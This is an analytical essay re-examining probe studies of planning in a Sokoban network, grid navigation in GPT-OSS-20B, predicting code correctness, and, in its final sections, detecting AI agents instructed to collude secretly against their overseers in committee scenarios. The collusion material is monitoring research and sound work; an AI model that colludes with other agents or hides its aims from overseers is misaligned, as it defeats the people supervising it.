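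A further experiment changed whether the agent solved the level, as well as its route. In each of the 200 levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels by default, though it solved most of them when given extra steps to think. Adding the probe's vector for entering the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, made it solve levels that it otherwise failed. In layer 2, however, the corridor vector was highly successful, but the box vector did no better than random vectors.

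### The second group's probes

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues did, and probed it on a set of hard levels. Their probes for box and agent directions use nearly the same labels, but each probe reads 192 activations per square, drawn from all three layers. Two more probes predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

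They also used a more precise intervention than adding a fixed vector. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's output for the chosen direction to a target value and set its outputs for the other directions to zero. They report that on hard levels the effect appears only with this method.

| Probe | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
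| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% |

These F1 scores are not comparable with the macro F1 scores above, because the levels are harder and Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the counts for all labels before calculating a single F1. They presumably left out the "never" label. If they had included it, this score would equal accuracy, and a rule that always answers "never" would probably score at least 86.4%.

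A separate probe for the next action (up, down, left or right) had an F1 of 85.0% for left and 92.2% for right. Combining many activations in the probe gained almost nothing over using single channels, which scored 85.1% and 91.7%.

The box-direction probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. It doesn't give a complete plan, because it leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and how the agent will walk between them. A plan that a probe can read also isn't necessarily a good one. The group trained a ResNet, a network without memory, which solved only 59.9% of a sample of medium-difficulty levels, yet the box-direction probe on it reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC's score.

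Three of the four probes predict at least reasonably well, but only the box-direction probe gives strong control over the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that many of its failures came from trying to force moves that would make the level unsolvable, so they also report a best case, which counts a success if any of three alternative moves works. By this measure, the box-direction probe's success rate rises from 49.3% to 82.5%. But three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the best case adds little evidence for their explanation. For the agent-direction probe, which has a 7.1% success rate, the same calculation gives 20%, close to its reported best case of 20.7%.

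*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains part of the weak result for agent directions. The researchers inspected every channel of the same network and found "path channels", each of which is active on squares that a box or the agent will leave in one particular direction. Changing the agent's path channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% figure is an underestimate because the test included cases where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels don't affect the agent in those cases.

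They conclude that the probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This seems right for agent directions but too strong for box directions, where the channels scored 86.3% and the probe 82.5%, each with an uncertainty of more than two points.

### A value probe that may be counting squares

Besides choosing moves, the DRC has a critic that estimates the reward the agent can expect from its current position. This estimate is the closest thing in either study to a prediction of the outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the critic's output and reported R², the share of the output's variance that the probes explained.

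| Input to the value probe | R², depending on layer |
|---|---|
| All activations in a layer | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| Activations at a single square | 41.0–79.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues think that their value probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. The second row suggests this simpler explanation for the R² of 99%, which would otherwise look like strong evidence that the network represents value. Averaging a channel over the board keeps its total activity but discards where it is active. If a channel is active on the squares of the planned path, its average is proportional to the path's length.

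The rules for reward show why a count would work so well. Each step costs 0.1, placing a box on a target earns 1, and finishing the level earns another 10. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. If the agent has one box left and will finish in T steps, the expected reward is

V = 11 × 0.97^(T−1) − 0.1 × (1 − 0.97^T) / 0.03.

This gives 4.6 for T = 20 and 1.0 for T = 40. Once the agent is on course to finish, the number of remaining steps largely determines the value, and that number can be estimated well from the number of squares on the agent's path.

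A high score therefore doesn't show that the network represents "value" separately, because a probe would score almost as well if the network held only a plan. A direct check would be to regress the critic's output on the number of squares the agent goes on to visit. If that regression also had an R² of about 97%, the value probe would have revealed nothing beyond the plan. Neither paper reports such a regression. Testing on levels where the agent must cross the same squares repeatedly would also help, because the number of squares visited would then differ from the number of steps.

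The square-counting explanation may apply to the network as well as to the probe. In the 2025 follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic probably counts active squares in the path channels. If so, the probe would have recovered the quantity the network uses for its estimate, though "value" would be a misleading name for it.

The probe is also limited by its label, which is the critic's estimate rather than the reward the agent later receives. The critic computes that estimate from the same activations, so a linear probe on all of them was likely to match it. The probe could reach an R² of 99% even if the critic were badly wrong about which levels the agent will solve.

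### What a failed probe shows

The DRC sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to where it began without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to finish its plan. When they made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They then trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. They took this to suggest that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

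The result is less clearly negative than that. If a share π of the steps are in cycles, always answering "yes" has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), so its F1 of 12.8% implies that about 6.8% of steps were in cycles. A probe can reach an F1 of 31.0% by flagging 31% of those steps and being right about 31% of the steps it flags. A flagged step would then be 4.5 times as likely as an average step to belong to a cycle. So the activations carry some information about cycles, though possibly only through something that correlates with them.

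The training data may also have hurt this probe. It excluded the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles on medium-difficulty levels begin in those steps. The agent also goes in circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable, so many of the remaining examples may have been unrelated to planning. The network also may not need to represent whether the agent is in a cycle. If the agent paces whenever its plan is incomplete, the relevant information is how complete the plan is. Consistent with this, the box-direction probe's F1 was 51% at the start of cycles and 68% at comparable steps outside them.

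A probe's success can depend heavily on the label it is trained to predict, as a negative result from Bush and colleagues shows. They trained probes on a layer's entire grid of activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, yet beat the raw-board baseline only by a small margin. The same activations contained the plan square by square, so testing only these probes could have led to the wrong conclusion that the agent doesn't plan. The plan was hard to turn into a numbered list of actions because the directions on the board don't show which of several paths the agent will follow first. Bush and colleagues conclude only that the agent doesn't plan by storing a list of actions for successive time steps.

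Automated researchers have since had trouble choosing probe labels too. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several AI systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the original paper's results. Their own system recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, while the other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The weaker systems appear, from their records, to have chosen unsuitable labels for their probes early on, which hindered all their later work.

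With enough data, a failed probe can show that a label can't be predicted from a weighted sum of the activations it was given. The network may still contain the information in another layer, in a non-linear form, or organised around a different concept. The failure is stronger evidence if the same method succeeds on a comparable label. The box-direction probe is only a partial control for the pacing probe, because each step provides one box label for every square of the board but only one pacing label.

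In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the DRC holds several plans at once or has a way of choosing between them. They had checked whether the value probe on single squares gave different values to different plans, and it didn't. In the follow-up a year later, the researchers examined the network's weights and found both multiple plans and a way of choosing between them. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes appeared in the path channels at first, and the stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. The strength of a route in these channels doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The network tends to choose whichever route connects the box to the target first, which would explain why a search for the value of each plan found nothing.

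## A language model navigating a grid

The Sokoban networks learned only one game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probes GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose, open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers probed it for the layout of a grid, the distance to a goal and the agent's next ten moves. The paper reports most of its scores with a weak baseline or none, but it gives enough detail to estimate better baselines.

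The grids are 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on a side, and the model receives the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. Wall density runs from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). The model outputs one move at a time and should reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran each grid ten times. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

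Objects that looked useful but weren't could also distract the model. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at three tokens, 2,880 numbers each, in layers 7, 15 and 23. They did this once at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, and again after the reasoning, just before it gave its move. Most results come from layer 15 before reasoning. The probes test how much information about the grid can be read from the activations at these three tokens.

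### Labelling every cell

The map probe receives the activations and the x and y coordinates of one cell, and predicts which of five classes the cell belongs to: agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Padding extends smaller grids to 15 × 15 so that one probe works for all sizes. Running the probe on every cell gives a decoded map of the grid. The researchers compared a linear probe with a small non-linear network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 1,024 hidden units.

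| Grid | Linear probe | MLP probe | Most common class (estimate) | Wall at the edge, open inside (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 20.3% | 72.4% | 57% | 88% |
| 9 × 9 | 28.7% | 69.4% | 51% | 86% |
| 11 × 11 | 31.6% | 74.7% | 52% | 85% |
| 13 × 13 | 27.6% | 70.7% | 56% | 84% |
| 15 × 15 | 39.1% | 69.0% | 58% | 83% |

(The paper's text gives 39.1% as the linear probe's average. Its chart shows that score only for the largest grids, and the five linear scores average 29.5%.)

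The last two columns are based on the assumptions that every grid has an outer wall, as the example grids in the prompts do, and that the number of inner walls rises evenly with density, from none up to the number in a loop-free maze. Weighting the MLP's published accuracy on each class by the resulting class proportions gives its overall score to within a percentage point at every grid size, so the assumptions can't be far off. The match also suggests that the overall scores leave out padding. The researchers report that the probe labels padding almost perfectly, and 176 of the 225 cells in a padded 7 × 7 grid are padding, so including them would have lifted the 7 × 7 score above 90%.

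A rule that uses only the size of the grid therefore beats the MLP by 10 to 17 points. The MLP can still be useful, because the rule never identifies the agent or the goal. Those two cells make up under 1% of a 15 × 15 grid, so missing them barely lowers the rule's overall accuracy. The study's published code has an option to balance the classes within each trajectory. A probe trained that way will label many open cells "goal", because goals were as common as open cells in its training data. This probably also explains why the linear probe scored lower than giving the same answer for every cell would.

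Recall, the share of a class's cells that get the right label, treats the classes more evenly. Averaged over wall, open, agent and goal, the MLP's recall is 84% on the smallest grids and 74% on the largest, compared with about 46% and 40% for the rule. Always giving the same label would result in 25%.

### Finding the goal

A probe can easily get high recall by marking many cells, so recall has to be read together with precision, the share of marked cells that are labeled correctly. The researchers also checked whether the cell with the highest probability of being the goal was the actual goal, and did the same for the agent's position.

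| Grid | Goal: recall / precision | Agent: recall / precision | Goal located | Agent located | Random guess (1/n²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 99% / 30% | 100% / 20% | 80% | 83% | 2.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 93% / 18% | 99% / 13% | 52% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 83% / 15% | 85% / 21% | 37% | 42% | 0.8% |
| 13 × 13 | 94% / 9% | 71% / 18% | 40% | 27% | 0.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 87% / 7% | 72% / 12% | 20% | 40% | 0.4% |

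Each grid has one goal, so recall divided by precision gives the average number of cells marked as the goal. This is about three on a 7 × 7 grid and 12 on a 15 × 15 grid. Twelve is roughly the number of cells within two steps of a given square. The map shows a blurred patch that usually includes the goal.

Locating the goal on 20% of the largest grids is poor for an overseer who wants to know where the agent is heading, but it is 45 times the rate of random guessing. (Guessing only squares inside the outer wall would be right once in 169 tries instead of once in 225, which changes little.) All ten location scores are multiples of 1/60, which fits the 60 test grids of each size, so 20% would be 12 grids, compared with an expected 0.3 from guessing. With so few grids, the standard error is around six points, and the rise in the agent's score from 27% to 40% between the two largest sizes may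 well be noise.

The scores fall mostly because the grids get larger. Cells marked as the goal are on average 0.78 squares from the actual goal on 7 × 7 grids and 2.33 squares from it on 15 × 15 grids, counting horizontal and vertical steps. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere inside the outer wall, always guessing the centre would miss by an average of 2.4 squares on the smaller grid and 6.5 on the larger. At all five sizes, the marked cells are about a third as far from the goal as the centre is.

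### Why the linear probe fails

The researchers conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly defines a "probe gap", an MLP's accuracy minus a linear readout's, and treats a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding.

The standard objection is that the MLP may be solving the task itself, which is why *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) relies on linear probes. In a grammar example from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the MLP probe often labelled singular proper names ending in -s as plurals, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had detected "proper name" and "looks plural" separately and combined them.

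In the grid study there is a simpler explanation for the gap. With activations h and a cell at (x, y), the linear probe's score for class c is

s_c = w_c·h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.

At any two cells of the same grid, the activations contribute equally to the probe's preference for "goal" over "open", so any difference in that preference comes from x and y alone. If the probe favors "goal" more at (3, 4) than at (10, 2) on one grid, it does so on every grid, wherever the goal is. Even if the encoding were perfectly linear, with one activation equal to the goal's column and another equal to its row, the probe couldn't mark the goal properly, because it would have to check whether x matches the column, and a weighted sum can't do that. The corridor example had the same difficulty with |a − g|.

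An MLP can make this comparison, and it is harmless for a probe to do so. The gap would therefore be expected even if the model stores the goal's position linearly, so it doesn't show whether the model does. A fair test would fit a linear regression from the activations alone to the goal's row and column, or train a separate linear probe for each cell. Linear storage is plausible, since Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that language models represent the positions of objects linearly.

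A network with random weights can help to check whether an MLP probe is computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. In the trained network, MLP probes recovered the board much better than linear ones. In a randomised network, they were barely better than linear probes and still mislabelled about a quarter of the squares. The trained network had evidently organised the board in a way that random weights do not. This did not establish that it stored the board non-linearly, however. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that a linear probe works when it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

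The grid study has no random network and no control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) did use a control task. Its MLP probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 91.2% of the time on a task about the first letter of a word, and 34.6% with control labels, a selectivity of 57 points. The same MLP should also be tested on any rival input, as in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), where the MLP did worse than logistic regression on simple word counts.

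### Distance to the goal

The distance probes are a small test of the linear explanation, because they predict one number for the whole grid, the length of the shortest path, and have no cell coordinates to compare.

| | Average error, before reasoning | Average error, after | R², before | R², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| MLP | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps | 0.40 | 0.36 |

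The two kinds of probe score about the same here, and the linear probe has the higher R² both times. We would expect this if the coordinates caused most of the difficulty on the maps.

Dividing a probe's error by √(1 − R²) gives a rough estimate of the error of a constant guess, assuming the probe's errors are spread in the same pattern as the distances. The estimates for the four probes range from 3.3 to 4.5 steps, so each probe's error is about one step smaller than a constant guess's.

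Grid size is a harder baseline to beat, since larger grids have longer paths and the model can easily detect a grid's size. For open grids of the five sizes, with the agent and the goal on random squares, predicting the average distance for each size would give an R² of about 0.27. Wall density should also help, because walls force detours. A probe could get much of its 0.42 by detecting a grid's size and wall density, even if the model had not located the goal.

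The researchers take the MLP's 2.67 as evidence that reasoning gives the model a more accurate sense of distance. The linear probe's results support this on both measures, but the MLP's R² fell, which means its typical error shrank while its largest errors grew.

### The next ten moves

To look for plans, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer, a far more powerful model than a linear probe, to predict the agent's next ten moves from the three tokens. They measured how often the first N moves were all correct and compared this with guessing each move at random. Random guessing gets all N moves right with probability 0.25^N.

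| First N moves all correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | 0.25^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Random guessing is far too easy a baseline for the decoder's four-move score, because agents often walk in straight lines. Before reasoning, the decoder gets all four moves right 13% of the time, more than thirty times the rate for random guessing. Suppose that 70% of moves repeat the previous one. Picking a direction at random and repeating it would then get four moves right 0.25 × 0.7³ = 8.6% of the time. Repeating the decoder's own first prediction, which is right 40.3% of the time before reasoning, would get 0.403 × 0.7³ = 13.8%, slightly more than the decoder's score. The 70% is invented, but anyone can count the real figure from the public trajectories. Without it, the four-move score is not evidence of a plan beyond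 the first move.

Reasoning makes the next move easier to decode, but on 11 × 11 grids it lowers the MLP's map accuracy from 75% to 60%. Goal recall falls from 83% to 56% and goal precision from 15% to 4%, so the MLP marks about 14 cells as the goal instead of five or six and still misses the real one more often. The researchers interpret this as a shift from the layout of the grid towards choosing the next action.

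That may be right for these three tokens, but it may not describe the whole model, which can still use the grid and its own earlier reasoning. The researchers note that the model has usually chosen its next move by the end of its reasoning, but the decoder finds that move at these tokens only 53.9% of the time. Since the decoder can miss a decision the model has already made, its failure to find a map at these tokens doesn't show that the model has lost the map.

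The evidence that longer plans fade after reasoning is weaker still. On a test set of 300 runs, 13% against 9% is 39 runs against 27, and the gap is about 1.6 standard errors if one treats the two scores as separate samples. (Scores such as 40.31% can't come from 300 runs. They would fit 191, which makes the gap less convincing.)

### Mistakes on the true grid and on the decoded map

The researchers also used the decoded maps to explain the agent's mistakes. If an agent believes the goal is on the left when it is on the right, moving left is sensible. The researchers therefore computed the optimal moves on each decoded map, with the agent and the goal at their most probable cells, and counted how many mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map.

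| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

They conclude that inaccurate beliefs account for a substantial fraction of the failures, particularly on sparse grids. The last column needs a baseline too. In open space, two of the four moves are optimal, or one if the goal is in the agent's row or column, so a map unrelated to the agent's beliefs would still make a quarter to a half of all mistakes look sensible. The 37.4% in the densest grids is within that range, and those grids produce over 40% of the mistakes if each density contributes equally many moves. The figures for densities of 0.2 and 0.4 are well above the range and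 are the best evidence for the claim.

At every grid size, the decoded map predicts the agent's moves slightly or clearly worse than the true grid does, though it should predict them better if it captured what the agent believes. The paper's appendix reports the reverse statistic. On 7 × 7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that look wrong on the decoded map are right on the true grid. Combined with the other averages, this implies that about 8.6% of all moves on those grids fit only the true grid and 1.3% fit only the decoded map. So when the two disagree on 7 × 7 grids, the agent mostly acts on the true layout, and the error is the probe's. On 15 × 15 grids, the two shares are about equal, at 13%.

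The researchers suggest that picking a single cell for the goal ignores how blurry the decoded map is. In their conference poster, they allow up to ten candidate positions and find that the maps then explain more of the agent's moves. But each extra position makes more moves count as optimal, and the paper had called a similar method "rather loose". A better check would replace each decoded map with one from another grid of the same size and density, keeping the number of candidates the same. If the swapped maps explained nearly as many mistakes, the claim about beliefs would fail.

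An intervention gives some evidence that the model does not rely on the layer 15 map alone to choose its moves. On 7 × 7 grids, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, then copied activations from the model's run on one version of the grid into its run on the other. Copying them at a single layer, including layer 15, where the researchers had decoded the maps, never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Copying them at all layers always changed it. The researchers infer that the model spreads the relevant information over many layers. The map at layer 15 could then be one of several copies, or a by-product that the model does not use when it moves.

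## Checking probes against simple text cues: a strong result and a weak one

Most of the grid probes were compared with random guessing or had no baseline. A language model's input is text, so a harder baseline, such as one that uses word counts, is often easy to build. A 2026 probe for whether a model's code will work kept most of its score after one such check. A probe for agents told to collude scored little above chance, and word counts alone separated its two classes.

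### Predicting whether code will work

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether a probe can predict if a model's code will be correct before the model has written any of it. The test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, on 444 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the unit tests on 178 problems and failed on 266, so always predicting failure is right 59.9% of the time.

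Di Cicco recorded the 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt in each of the last eight layers, 29 to 36. The pipeline puts the activations on the same scale, replaces them with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep 95% of their variance (principal component analysis), and fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Di Cicco repeated this on 50 random splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing, and used nested cross-validation to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 of the 50 splits. The choice of layer hardly mattered, since the average cross-validation scores of the eight layers were all between 0.873 and 0.878.

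| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
| Activations with the effect of length removed | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it will fail, the probe scores the first higher 88% of the time (an AUROC of 0.881). Di Cicco doesn't report accuracy. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with the same spread for passes and failures, this AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 80%, or 20 points above the majority-class baseline. Under the same assumptions, prompt length would reach about 64%.

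The margins in the table show only how precisely 50 splits estimate the average score on these 444 problems. The probe's score would vary more across new sets of 444 problems, with a standard error of roughly 0.02, but its lead over prompt length is still far too large to be luck.

### Removing the effect of length

Pass rates differ with prompt length, and a model's activations very likely contain some information about length, so part of the probe's score could come from length. To check this, Di Cicco used residualisation, which removes the part of each activation that a linear function of prompt length can predict.

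For activation j and a prompt of L tokens, one fits an ordinary linear regression on the training problems,

h_j = a_j + b_j L + r_j,

and keeps only the remainder r_j. Suppose an activation averages 0.5 plus 0.002 for every token. In a 400-token prompt it should be 1.3. If it is actually 1.6, the remainder is 0.3. Di Cicco did this for all 2,560 activations, applied the same lines to the test problems, and trained the probe on the remainders. On the training data, every remainder has zero correlation with length, and so does any weighted sum of them.

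The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. The method removes only linear effects, so an activation that peaks for medium-length prompts would still carry information about length. That remaining information could not bring a probe close to 0.842 by itself, because Di Cicco also tried to predict success from length with a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network, and none of them beat the 0.657 of the logistic regression.

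The drop of 0.039 also doesn't isolate how much the probe relied on length. If harder problems have longer descriptions, subtracting length removes part of what the activations encode about difficulty.

### Difficulty, topic and wording

Di Cicco checked only one cue, length. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, and a small model presumably solves far more of the easy ones. The following pass rates are invented, but they are consistent with the real totals.

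| Tier | Problems | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 148 | 126 | 22 |
| Medium | 148 | 44 | 104 |
| Hard | 148 | 8 | 140 |

Predicting from each problem's tier alone would then give an AUROC of 0.87, almost the same as the probe's. The probe might be detecting only that a problem looks hard. That could still be useful to an overseer, but the overseer could get the same information from the tier label. The probe might also be detecting the topic, if for instance the model is good at string problems and bad at graph problems. The model's output was also limited to 1,024 tokens. If the model reached that limit on some problems, a probe could predict those failures by detecting that the answer would be long.

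*LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses a text baseline that is harder to beat on the same benchmark. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the words of each prompt to predict whether the model solves the problem at least once in five attempts. They weighted the words using TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs and gives less weight to words that occur in many prompts.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Words | Length |
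|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Length predicts success about as poorly here as it did for Di Cicco, but word counts come within six points of the probe for two models and beat it for the third. The probe's leads of five and six points are uncertain, because the first model solved about 48 of the 341 test problems, which gives each of its scores near 0.9 a standard error of around 0.03. If word counts did as well on Di Cicco's problems, the probe would beat them by far less than the 22 points by which it beats length.

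The probe's lead is clearer on mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B on low reasoning effort, the probe scored 0.848 on the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark, compared with 0.771 for word counts. One dataset gives difficulty scores, based on students' results, for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The probe predicted the model's failures on these problems better than those scores did, so here, at least, it isn't just detecting what students find hard.

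The researchers tried probes at each of the last few tokens of the prompt, which are formatting markers that follow the question and open the model's turn. At each position they tried every layer with eight penalty strengths, then kept the probe that scored best on validation problems. With so many candidates, the chosen probe's validation score can be far too high. For GPT-OSS-20B on medium effort, the probe chosen for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, scored 0.921 on the validation problems and 0.629 on the test problems.

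### What more reasoning does to the signal

GPT-OSS-20B can reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers. The researchers used a probe on activations from before the reasoning began to predict whether the most common of five answers would be correct. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, although the model solved more problems as effort increased. They concluded that extended reasoning makes the success signal harder to read. The pattern is less uniform when the sets are scored separately and AMC is included.

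| Problems | Low: probe / words | Medium: probe / words | High: probe / words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 / 0.771 | 0.842 / 0.781 | 0.855 / 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 / 0.670 | 0.660 / 0.580 | 0.680 / 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 / 0.602 | 0.600 / 0.528 | 0.375 / 0.339 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 / 0.692 | 0.735 / 0.649 | 0.691 / 0.625 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. At high effort the model failed only two of them, so the AUROC is computed from just 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of one failed and one solved problem. The probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. With so few pairs, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.21, so 0.375 is well within one standard error of 0.5. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

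Another of the paper's conclusions depends on the same 30 AIME problems. At high effort, an MLP probe averaged 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64, which the researchers took as a sign that the information survives in a non-linear form. But the MLP's higher average came from AIME, where it scored 0.858. It did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from AMC, which has 2,975 test problems. As reasoning effort rose, the probe's score there fell from 0.793 to 0.691, and the score from word counts fell from 0.692 to 0.625. The model's success rate rose from 60% to 84%, and the remaining failures may be harder to predict from the question by any method. Part of the probe's decline therefore probably comes from the outcome being predicted rather than from the activations. On MATH the probe's score didn't decline at all, so more reasoning doesn't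 always weaken the signal.

The paper's main application also needs a stronger baseline. The researchers used the probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. They report that this cut costs on MATH by about 70% with no loss of accuracy, compared with using high effort for every problem, which costs $40.00 and gets 92.0% right. But using medium effort for every problem costs $11.78 and gets 91.4% right without a probe. Using the probes got 91.7% right at a similar cost, $10.35.

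### A probe for agents told to collude

The weak result comes from a July 2026 experiment that used prompts from the NARCBench benchmark. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* to study secret collusion, in which several AI agents cooperate against the interests of their overseers. In each of its 50 core scenarios, a committee of agents has to make a decision. Some agents receive a private instruction to steer the committee towards a particular option.

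The July researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 of these prompts, 100 with an honest role and 100 with an instruction to collude. They trained a separate logistic regression on the last token's activations in each of nine layers (13 to 20, and 24). AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 when they split the prompts randomly, and from 0.55 to 0.63 when they held out whole scenarios.

No layer was clearly better than the others. Layer 14 had the highest AUROC, 0.656 (95% interval 0.576 to 0.729). Layer 19 was among the lowest at 0.606, but its interval (0.526 to 0.681) overlaps much of that range. Layer 13 had the best Brier score. All nine probes used the same 200 prompts, and the best of the nine scores is partly due to luck.

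The Brier scores ranged from 0.254 to 0.301. With balanced classes, answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25, so the probe's probabilities were worse than this constant answer in every layer, even though it ranked the prompts slightly better than chance. This happens when a probe is overconfident. A probe that always answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it had answered 0.6 or 0.4 instead, it would have scored 0.24. The overconfidence is probably due to overfitting, since the probe was trained on fewer than 200 prompts and each layer of this model has 4,096 activations.

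The scores on held-out scenarios are very coarse. Each scenario has two prompts of each kind, which makes four pairs with one prompt of each kind, so its AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For a probe that guesses, these values have a standard deviation of 0.32, and the observed standard deviations were 0.33 to 0.37. Averaging over 50 scenarios reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

The researchers suspected that random splits had let the probe learn the structure of particular scenarios. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. When they tested on held-out scenarios instead, scores dropped in eight of the nine layers, but the largest drop was 0.06, little more than one standard error. The layers process the same prompts and their scores tend to move together, so the eight drops are not independent evidence. The two scores also measure slightly different things, because the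 researchers compared prompts across all scenarios with random splits but only within each scenario with held-out ones.

A bigger problem is that a TF-IDF classifier on the instructions clearly separated the two classes, even after the researchers removed the agents' names and cut all prompts to the same length. The most useful words named the targeted option, which appears only in the collusion instructions. A perfect probe score would thus have been no evidence that the model represents collusion, since the probe could have relied on the same words. The low score is also weak evidence about anything subtler, because the probe mostly failed to recover an instruction stated in the prompt.

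### The instruction and the decision

The positive label in the July experiment means that the model was told to collude. It doesn't show whether the model would have done so, and instructed models often don't. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran full discussions in the same 50 scenarios with agents based on Qwen3-14B. All the instructed agents voted for the target in only 412 of 1,000 attempts.

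They added agents who receive the collusion instruction but refuse it, because a note in their prompt says they have decided not to take part. A probe trained in the usual way, on colluders and honest agents, could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) because it had learned to detect the instruction, which both groups receive. Four facts about the discussion, such as message length and speaking position, separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.883, without any access to the model. The same facts separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542.

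Mohsin and Rahman then trained two more probes. The first included the refusers among its negative examples. For the second, they gave all agents the same prompt, let each decide whether to join, and labeled each agent by its decision.

| AUROC | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full prompt | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
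| Agents with a free choice, joining or refusing | 0.86 | 0.98 |

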